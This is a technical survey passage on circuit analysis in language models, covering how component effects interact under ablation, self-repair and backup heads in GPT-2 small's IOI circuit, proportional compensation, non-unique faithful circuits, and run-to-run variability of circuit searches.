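The single-component measure is the effect in clean surroundings minus the effect in corrupted ones. The cross-component measure reverses this order, since it is A's effect when B is already ablated minus A's effect when B is intact.

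On IOI, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, ablating all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68, less than when the circuit alone was ablated. The same ordering held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. Shi and colleagues had seen something similar when they ablated edges. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 once the circuit is ablated, and this change is the cross-component interaction of −2.52. A faithfulness test keeps the circuit intact, so it measures only the first of these two effects.

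The early MLPs that help GPT-2 small complete a span of years give a simpler case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the average logit of the correct year endings minus that of the incorrect ones. Ablating MLP 1 lowered this difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. Each therefore matters more when the other is missing, which suggests that their functions partly overlap. The researchers who first described this circuit saw the early MLPs mostly as a chain, in which each relies on those before it. In a pure chain, every interaction would be negative, meaning that ablating two MLPs together would have less effect than the sum of ablating each alone. The interactions of MLP 0 with the next three MLPs are negative, but those of MLP 2 with MLPs 1 and 3 are positive. Resampling gave the same signs as mean ablation.

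### Compiled models hide the problem

Interactions are mostly absent in transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models from a public benchmark, and in 99 of them every interaction was essentially zero. Even in the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of cases where patching a component changed the output.

The compiler gives each program variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can therefore produce an interaction only if a later operation combines that component's output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts.

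Compiled models are therefore an unusually easy test for a method that scores edges one at a time. Success on them is weak evidence that the method would find components whose effects depend on one another in a trained model.

### Interaction as information

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should measure interactions instead of trying to remove them, since a nonlinear model will usually have them. They distinguish three patterns on IOI. Most name mover heads and the backup heads that resemble them have positive denoising effects and negative interactions, so they contribute less when the rest of the model has clean activations. Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have denoising effects near zero and positive interactions, so they contribute only when other components also have clean activations. The two negative name mover heads have negative denoising effects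 and positive interactions.

A single component's interaction with the others is easy to measure, because it only requires patching that component in both directions. If the interaction is large, the component's score depends on the prompt, and ranking components by noising alone may be misleading. It is harder to work out which other components are responsible, and the signs of the interactions aren't enough to identify them.

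A negative single-component interaction suggests that another head has the same function. Four backup heads behave much like name mover heads and have negative interactions, but three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name mover heads are ablated. Another backup head, 10.2, has an interaction of only −0.07, but its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name mover heads are ablated.

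A positive cross-component interaction is ambiguous too. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover head have one, but these heads don't replace each other. Ablating head 8.6 shrinks head 10.7's harmful effect from −1.25 to −0.62, which counts as a positive change. By contrast, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have negative cross-component interactions, which is consistent with a chain in which one head uses what another has written.

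Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these numbers because Wang and colleagues had already labelled the heads, partly by ablating whole groups. They had no such labels for the early MLPs, and their account of the overlap there is more tentative. They acknowledge that only a search through combinations is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that such a search is impossible for current models. Testing all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is feasible, at 10,296 joint ablations per prompt, but would still miss any interaction that needs three heads. Measuring interactions can help a researcher decide which combinations to test, but the researcher still has to test them.

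### Other tests of additivity

In their factual recall experiments on GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda also restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers and compared each group's joint effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. When they used noise as the corruption and measured effects by probability, the highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for groups of 3 layers, 1.75 times for groups of 5, and 1.59 times for groups of 10. These joint effects exceed the sums, which under denoising is the AND pattern.

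Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations for why restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each alone. The layers may carry out a computation that none of them can complete alone, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from passing from one to the next. Measuring the effect in probability could also account for part of the gap. If two patches each raise the right answer's logit by 1, and all other logits stay the same, a probability of 10% rises to about 23% with one patch and 45% with both. The joint gain in probability is then a third larger than the sum of the separate gains, even though the logit gains add exactly. The choice of measure can't explain the whole gap, because Zhang and Nanda typically saw one of at least 20% across measures, group sizes and types of corruption. They advise patching single layers first, and reading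 the result for a group as an effect of the whole group.

The combined effect of ablating several components can also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. He used sparse autoencoders to find features, and chose eight groups of three features with related biological labels from layers 0, 5 and 11. He ablated the features in each group singly and in combination, and measured the effect on features in layer 17. In 94.1% of 5,000 cases, ablating all three had a smaller effect than the sum of the three separate effects. It had a larger effect in 0.14%. On average, ablating two features had 74% of the summed effect, and ablating all three had 59%.

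The table of gates suggests nearly the opposite of Kendiukhov's conclusion that the features are highly redundant and that the model has no gates requiring several of them at once. If two features carry copies of the same information, ablating one should do little and ablating both should do much more, so the joint effect would be above the sum of the separate effects. An AND gate or a chain produces a joint effect below the sum under ablation. A chain is plausible here, since each group contains features from successive parts of the model and ablating the earliest may remove what the later ones depend on. The effect on a downstream feature may also level off once that feature is inactive.

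His sum also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. If one ablation changes a feature by 2, another changes it by −1, and the two together change it by exactly 1, the effects are perfectly additive. But his formula gives a sum of 2 + 1 = 3, so this case is counted as below the sum. The experiment is therefore good evidence that separate scores overstate joint effects in this model, but it doesn't do much to show that components are redundant.

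The drop from 74% to 59% does not show that three features overlap more than their pairwise interactions would predict. If three features had equal effects and interacted only in pairs, a figure of 74% for pairs would imply 48% for groups of three, which is lower than 59%.

### Synergy and redundancy in the same pair

Components have *synergy* when they contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, as in an AND gate. They have *redundancy* when they contribute less than that sum, as in an OR gate. Many measures give each pair of components one number, positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that one number per pair is not enough.

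Their proof uses an output that is 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. Knowing two of the inputs doesn't help us predict the output unless we also know the third. Some established measures therefore give every pair a score of zero, which misses the synergy. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of 1/4 or −1/4, although no pair has any effect of its own. The proof covers effects that exist only among three or more inputs, and Aghilar and colleagues say it doesn't rule out pairwise scores in general.

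Synergy and redundancy can also cancel within a pair. Suppose the output is 1 only when at least two of the components A, B and C are on. A and B then form an AND gate when C is off, and an OR gate when C is on, because either of them is then enough. Averaged over the two states of C, the synergy from the AND gate and the redundancy from the OR gate cancel, so the pair gets a score of zero, as if the effects of A and B added up.

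For each pair of components, Aghilar and colleagues instead record the largest synergy and the largest redundancy across all states of the other components. They did this for ten heads of the IOI circuit by testing all 1,024 combinations of the heads' states.

| Pairs of heads | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Two name mover heads | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
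| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The last two rows match what other methods have found. S-inhibition heads depend on the signal from induction heads, while duplicate token and induction heads deliver much the same signal by different routes. The name mover heads show both synergy and redundancy, which a single score would have combined. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs within the same group as mainly redundant, but their figures for name mover and S-inhibition heads show more synergy than redundancy.

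These values are maxima over 256 states of the other eight heads, so they show the largest effect a pair can have rather than its usual effect. Some of those states may never occur in a normal run. In the same experiment, the contribution of a single head also varied widely with the state of the other nine. It ranged from −1.21 to 0.19 for head 9.6 and from 0.32 to 1.82 for head 8.6, and a patching score for either head gives only one value in its range.

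### Making effects add by freezing attention

Another response is to change the model so that effects do add. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), do this for one prompt at a time. The researchers replace the model's MLPs with a learned substitute made of sparse features. They add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the altered model gives the original output on that prompt. Then they freeze every head's attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values from the original run.

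With the attention weights frozen, a head moves vectors between positions in fixed proportions. The input to each feature is then a plain sum:

input to feature t = Σₛ (activation of s) × (fixed weight from s to t) + constant

where s runs over the earlier features, the token embeddings and the error terms. Each term in the sum becomes an edge in the graph. If one edge contributes 2 to a feature's input and another contributes 3, the two together contribute exactly 5, and nobody has to test the combination.

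The additivity holds only up to the feature's input. A feature passes on its input only if it exceeds a threshold, so the effects of removing earlier features can still interact. Suppose two edges contribute 3 each and the threshold is 4. The feature outputs 6 with both edges present and 0 if either is missing. Removing one edge therefore lowers the output by 6, as does removing both, although the graph attributes only 3 to each. The error terms add up like any other input, but they carry information that can't be explained using the graph.

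A larger omission is the computation that determines where heads attend. In an ordinary run, a head's output is the product of its attention weights and its values, and both depend on earlier components. Suppose a name mover head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.6, and the value it copies from there would add 5 to Mary's logit at a weight of 1. The head then adds 3. If ablating the S-inhibition heads halves the attention weight, the contribution falls to 1.5. A graph with frozen attention attributes the whole 3 to the path from the word "Mary" and none of it to the signal that directed attention there. Anthropic's researchers list this omission among the method's limitations. On IOI, it would include the step by which GPT-2 small uses the repeated "John" to select "Mary".

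## Compensation by other components after an ablation

Freezing attention stops heads from responding to upstream changes, but an ordinary ablation freezes nothing, so later components receive an altered residual stream and may change their outputs. If they compensate for part of what the ablation removed, the score falls by less than the ablated component contributed. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

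Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two changes. A head's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds directly to the logit of the correct next token. Then

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, and ablating the head reduces that effect to about zero. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who took the drop of 0.2 as the head's contribution would underestimate it by more than half.

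The figure of 0.3 is a net result. Some later components may do worse without the head's output, while others compensate. A loss of 0.2 and a compensation of 0.5 would also give 0.3. The measure therefore suits heads that write the answer directly, such as name mover heads, better than heads that affect the answer mainly through later components.

### The backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered the problem when they ablated the three name mover heads of the IOI circuit together and GPT-2 small still did the task. They compared the other heads' direct effects before and after the ablation and found eight that now contributed much more to the right name. They called these backup name mover heads.

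*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the same experiment. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups were already active in normal runs, with a combined direct effect of 0.57, and this rose to 1.68 after the ablation. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, which is the OR pattern under ablation.

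McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and resample-ablated whole layers. They expected each ablation to do at least as much damage as the layer's direct effect, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers use. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the direct effect.

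In one example from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023), after attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed more to the predicted token's logit. This response is called the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs that normally lower this logit also lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The linear relationship between a layer's direct effect and the compensation for its ablation was strongest at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation there came from the MLPs.

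McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show how much these two responses differ. In the model, one component writes x, which normally equals u, and a later component writes f, so the output is y = x + f.

| Later component | f | y in a normal run | y after setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −x | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | 0 if x = u, otherwise u | u | u |

Ablating x leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and replacement. In erasure, a later component was cancelling x's effect and has nothing to cancel after the ablation. In replacement, the later component was inactive and takes over x's role when x is ablated. The output is therefore not enough to tell them apart, and a researcher has to look at what the later component does in both the normal and ablated runs.

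### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and IOI is a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, and models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Since most heads matter on only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was highest.

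Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's direct effect, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

One mechanism of self-repair is *anti-erasure*. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the self-repair is 0.7x. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP and looked at the tokens where that MLP compensated most. The neuron that compensated most had usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward.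 In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

The other mechanism is layer normalisation, which divides the final stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and S falls to S′. If all the other components keep their outputs,

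change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Ablating the head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.31, although no other head or MLP has changed its output. This can happen even to a head with no components after it.

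The baseline affects how often the rescaling helps. For one head in Pythia-160M, S fell on 90.7% of the selected tokens with resampling, 98.8% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, but they stress that this is only a rough indication. They capped the figure for each token between 0% and 100% because some values were extreme, and capping can turn noise into a positive average. If rescaling restored 50% on half of the tokens and made the loss 50% worse on the other half, the true average would be 0%, but the capped average would be 25%.

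They don't think self-repair ruins the search for circuits. A few components have far larger effects than the rest, so underestimating their effects somewhat should rarely change which ones a researcher keeps. This argument applies only to components whose ablation still has some effect, so it doesn't cover a backup that matters only when another component is missing.

### Scoring heads after others are gone

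Gong and colleagues built a search method for such backups. The researcher first names a primary set, such as the three name mover heads. For every other head, *conditional co-ablation* then takes two measurements:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate the head as well, and measure how much further the output changes.

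The score is the second change minus the first. In the earlier example, heads A and B both copied the right name, and either was enough for a logit difference of 5, while C separately added 3. If A is the primary set, ablating B has no effect on the logit difference while A is present but reduces it by 5 once A is ablated, so B scores 5. Ablating C reduces it by 3 both times, so C scores 0 even though it is important.

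The actual method measures changes in the whole output distribution, so it doesn't require a known right answer. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect contains every interaction between that head and the primary set, including those that involve several members at once. The number of measurements still grows only with the number of heads.

The test measured how well the method picked out the eight documented backup heads from 141 candidates. AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen candidate that isn't a backup, so chance performance is 0.5.

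| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Measuring heads only after the removal works less well because it also gives high ranks to heads that already mattered before it. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads instead of the name movers, with similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the improvement doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. Rescaling can't explain it either, since holding the normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

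The AUC overstates the quality of the ranking because only 8 of the 141 heads count as correct. Average precision, which penalises wrong heads near the top more heavily, was 0.557. The labels are also uncertain, because three of the four backup heads most like name movers barely responded to ablating the name movers in the interaction measurements.

In a further test that doesn't depend on the labels, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze the method's eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random figure varied a lot. Freezing the eight documented backups instead lowered it by 0.57. Their combined direct effect had risen by 1.11, so one might have expected a drop of about that size. Presumably other components compensated for part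 of this intervention too.

The evidence is weaker outside the name mover circuit. In eleven of twelve tests across four groups of heads, the score agreed with the repair measured by freezing single heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also can't be used until someone has found a primary set.

### Compensation as a proportional response

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that an ablation activates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation is a fixed response already active in the intact model. A full ablation can't distinguish these accounts because it compares only two states, so Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed the signal that a full ablation removes.

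Their main task was to judge whether a statement is true or false, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. Let Δ be a core neuron's value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one, and m the midpoint between the two. Replacing the neuron's value with v then corresponds to a *dose*

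λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 is the normal value, −1 is the partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint between them. Suppose the neuron outputs 6 on every true statement and 2 on every false one, and the model is reading a true statement.

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from another true statement | 6 | +1 |
| Mean over equally many true and false statements | 4 | 0 |
| Resampled from a false statement | 2 | −1 |
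| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Mean ablation removes the neuron's evidence about the verdict. Resampling either leaves that evidence unchanged or reverses it, and zero ablation moves the neuron's activation further toward "false" than any false statement would. In real data, the dose for a given baseline also varies between statements. Mean ablation sometimes produced a dose as large as 5.1, because a modest displacement gives a large dose when the pair's Δ is small.

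Ahmad and colleagues claim that the contribution of a later unit to the verdict follows a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is what the unit contributes at the midpoint and γ is fixed. They call a unit with negative γ a *counterweight* and one with positive γ a *relay*. With own = 0 and γ = −0.3, a counterweight contributes −0.3 in a normal run, 0 when the core's evidence is gone, and +0.3 when that evidence is reversed. Its response looks like a rescue after an ablation, but the unit has followed the same rule throughout.

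The researchers tested 81 later units, mostly neurons, chosen because their output weights make words related to truth more or less likely. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at +½ and −½. The lines predicted 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

This is good evidence for a smooth response, but weaker evidence for a straight line. A quadratic curve through the same three points had less than a sixth of the line's squared error at the new doses. Below −1 the response levelled off, so the rule doesn't cover the zero ablation in the example.

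The measurements are also averages over hundreds of statements, and an average can be smooth even when the individual responses aren't. Suppose a neuron is off until the dose falls below some threshold and then switches fully on. If the thresholds for different statements are spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average response is a straight line. A proportional response on every statement would also average to a straight line, so the experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

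### Which earlier findings it explains

The proportional account fits erasure well. A component that subtracts in proportion to its input will subtract less when that input shrinks. This covers both the late MLPs in Chinchilla and the anti-erasure neurons described by Rushing and Nanda. It may also explain some of the noise in resampling experiments, because each draw changes the input by a different amount.

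Ahmad and colleagues tested IOI by changing name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 together. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the rule, all with negative slopes. An eighth, the negative name mover head 11.10, receives much of the signal through head 10.7 and followed the rule once the researchers also controlled 10.7. Head 10.7, the other negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope (−0.89) and is a clear case of erasure.

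The backup heads fit the rule less well. Five of the seven that Ahmad and colleagues tested had reliable slopes, but the steepest was only −0.13. A head with a negative slope can also still support the right answer. For example, a head with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0.1 in a normal run and 0.2 when the name movers' signal is gone. It supports "Mary" in both cases and contributes more when the name movers contribute less, so it is still a backup in the original sense, and the rule describes how it takes over.

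The sizes don't match either. Mean ablation of the two name movers typically amounts to a dose of about 0, one unit below normal. The five slopes add up to −0.31, so these backups should together contribute about 0.31 more. Gong and colleagues measured a much larger rise of 1.11, though the comparison is rough because they also removed a third name mover and measured only direct effects.

One possible reason is that the dose changes only which name the name movers copy. At every dose, their outputs keep whatever the two prompts have in common, including any sign that some name has been copied. A backup that responds to that sign would hardly react to the dose, but would react when the name movers' output disappears. Rushing and Nanda's work offers some support, since backup heads began to copy names when given the stream that the name movers normally read.

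The account also doesn't cover rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. But replacing a value with one from a nearly identical statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas zero ablation or replacement with a value from unrelated text often does. They also acknowledge that their results don't rule out the possibility that a component with no response in the intact model starts responding after an ablation.

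Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different kinds of compensation together. They zero-ablated heads that copy the right name in IOI prompts and divided the result exactly:

observed loss = direct effect removed − released suppression − backup response − effect of rescaling

Released suppression comes from heads that normally lower the right name's lead. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced compensation of 0.97. Released suppression from known heads supplied 0.32 of this, about a third, while the backup response supplied 0.51 and rescaling the remaining 0.14. The suppressing heads had lowered the lead by only 0.41 in normal runs, so ending their suppression could not by itself have restored 0.97. Some of the backup response may come from other components that suppress the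 answer, so 0.32 is not an upper limit on erasure.

### Function or by-product

Ablation never happens in normal use, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to compensate for it. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which rewards redundancy, might have produced the backup heads. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would also reward robustness to losing them.

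Part of self-repair comes from LayerNorm rescaling, which is not a mechanism for compensating for damage. It follows from the arithmetic of removing a vector that points the same way as the rest of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that self-repair was a dedicated mechanism. After finding this effect, they warned that other instances might also be side effects of pushing a model into states it never reaches on real text.

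Suppression seems to serve a purpose in the intact model. Gupta and colleagues measured the logit difference in favor of the correct name after each layer of six Pythia models. In the four smaller models, it rose above its final value partway through and then fell. In the two largest, it peaked at the output. They propose that suppressing heads correct the overshoot, in which case the compensation after an ablation is a side effect of that correction. The amount of suppression also broadly followed the size of the overshoot during training, but nobody has yet manipulated one to see whether the other changes.

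Backup heads may also be useful when nothing has been ablated. Rushing and Nanda discuss the *iterative inference* hypothesis, under which each layer improves the current guess at the next token. A later head would then copy a name whenever no earlier head had done so, either because the earlier head was ablated or because the text didn't trigger it. Consistent with this, the backup heads copy names on some ordinary text. But previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can't describe every component.

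Compensation can make a model more robust even if it is a by-product. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The heads were still running, so compensation doesn't require an ablation, and it reduces the harm from a kind of damage that occurs when people compress models.

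Compensation also depends on the model's size. When Gupta and colleagues removed a direct effect of 0.5 from Pythia-410M, the model made up for about 0.55, slightly more than it lost. Pythia-12B made up for only about 0.12. On this task, ablation would make the small model's heads look useless, but would show about three quarters of the direct effect of the large model's heads.

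## What a faithful circuit leaves undecided

A model that can compensate for a missing head has more than one way to produce the same answer, so more than one circuit may pass a faithfulness test. Yet researchers often present a faithful circuit as the mechanism behind a behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which this inference fails even for perfectly faithful circuits. The network in the example takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six components, and its output is 1 when an odd number of them output 1.

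| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | 0 |

The outputs of v₂ and v₃ cancel, and so do those of v₄ and v₅, so the network always outputs x₂. If we set all other components to 0, v₁ alone also gives x₂, and so do v₂ and v₄ together. These two circuits share no components, and each matches the network on every input. The smaller size of v₁ is a reason to prefer it, but ablating v₂ or v₄ in the intact network also changes the output on some inputs.

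### Several circuits for one task

In 2025, Méloux and others examined every candidate explanation for some small networks trained on logical functions. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's group found many circuits with zero error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

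A language model has too many subgraphs to check them all, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained masks to search for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. After one mask found a circuit, they trained another with a penalty for using the same edges. They set everything outside a circuit to zero and counted an IOI prompt as correct if the right name scored higher than the wrong one.

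This gave two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, that both got every prompt right. They share 96 edges, an *overlap* of 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit had an accuracy above 91%. Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance, although two random circuits the size of A and B would share only about 46 edges.

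They conclude that both circuits are active in normal runs, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. Their figures make this doubtful. Removing A from the model leaves about 93% of B's edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, roughly chance level. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the thousands of other edges still present stop B from working.

They then repeated the search 20 times and found only 11 edges that all the circuits shared, which they take as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and the 11 edges alone got over 90% of prompts right.

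An exhaustive search among those 11 edges found three that together reach 86.7% without the others. They form a chain from the input to MLP 0, then to the values of head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover head, which normally lowers the score of the right name in the intact model. A likely explanation is that the head attends equally to every position when its queries and keys receive nothing from the input. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, about twice as much as that of "Mary", which occurs once. If so, these three edges solve the task by counting names.

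Chen and colleagues argue that no single one of the three edges is necessary. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This pattern is hard to explain by the chain alone, because removing one edge already breaks the chain.

When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. They found accurate circuits when they searched separately on prompts with each order of names, but fixing the order makes the task easier. If the indirect object always comes first, a circuit can get every prompt right by choosing the first name, without detecting that the other name repeats.

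The number of alternatives also depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce. With edge pruning, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6% when the training loss covered only the task, and 34% when the circuit had to match the model's whole output distribution. The stricter objective constrains the circuits more, but they still differ considerably.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that alternatives should exist. If each edge adds some amount to the score, many sets of edges will have nearly the same total, just as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. The number of possible sets grows so fast with the model's size that such matches become unavoidable. Small differences between the totals don't change the answer as long as the right name leads by a clear margin. The proof assumes that contributions add up, at least locally, which is less safe to assume when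 most of the model is set to zero.

### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges can compute the answer in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and should predict the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. The team ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

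The circuits for rare words were larger and contained edges that the others lacked. But edges found in only one frequency band also improved performance in the others, which is evidence against a special mechanism for rare words. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also suggested that the model represents the words in interchangeable ways. Repeated searches within one band gave different edges, so part of the variation comes from the search.

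A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, their tests detected the difference. On the main task, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. They would also miss mechanisms that differ only in the token positions where they act, because each edge in the circuits covers all positions.

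The two papers, which share an author, Jingcheng Niu, agree that a task doesn't determine a single list of edges, but they differ on what this means. Showing that A and B work differently would require testing what their components compute, because low overlap and equal accuracy are not enough. The three-edge circuit may well use a different method from the full model, in which case it imitates the model's behaviour instead of explaining it.

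Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's nodes, instead of only the selected edges, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They compared ACDC with EAP-IG at equal circuit size, a comparison missing from the common benchmark. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC preserved 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG preserved only 2% to 15%. They attribute the gap to EAP-IG ranking each edge independently, which can leave the chosen edges disconnected.

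Different tasks can also yield similar circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used EAP-IG to find circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. Circuits found for the same task with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, another attribution method, overlapped by only 23%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

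Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task than circuits of whole heads and MLPs, but they varied from prompt to prompt. For the median task and model, only 3.9% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts. So a circuit of whole heads and MLPs may mostly show what the model needs for any task, and a circuit of neurons may mostly reflect the prompt it was found on.

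### How much a circuit varies from run to run

A circuit search usually averages each edge's score over a sample of prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that the resulting circuit is a statistical estimate. Another sample would give different averages and perhaps a different circuit, but researchers rarely report how much the results vary between samples.

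When each edge of GPT-2 small was patched exactly, one prompt at a time, an edge's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The average can still be reliable despite such variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. The search will nearly always keep an edge that scores far above the cut-off. But many edges may score close to the cut-off, and small errors then determine which of those the search keeps.

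Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), the span of years and subject-verb agreement.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from one dataset, with repeats | 56% | 44% |
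| New datasets of the same kind | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 80% | 15% |

The last row leaves out subject-verb agreement, so the rows aren't fully comparable. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 redrawn datasets.

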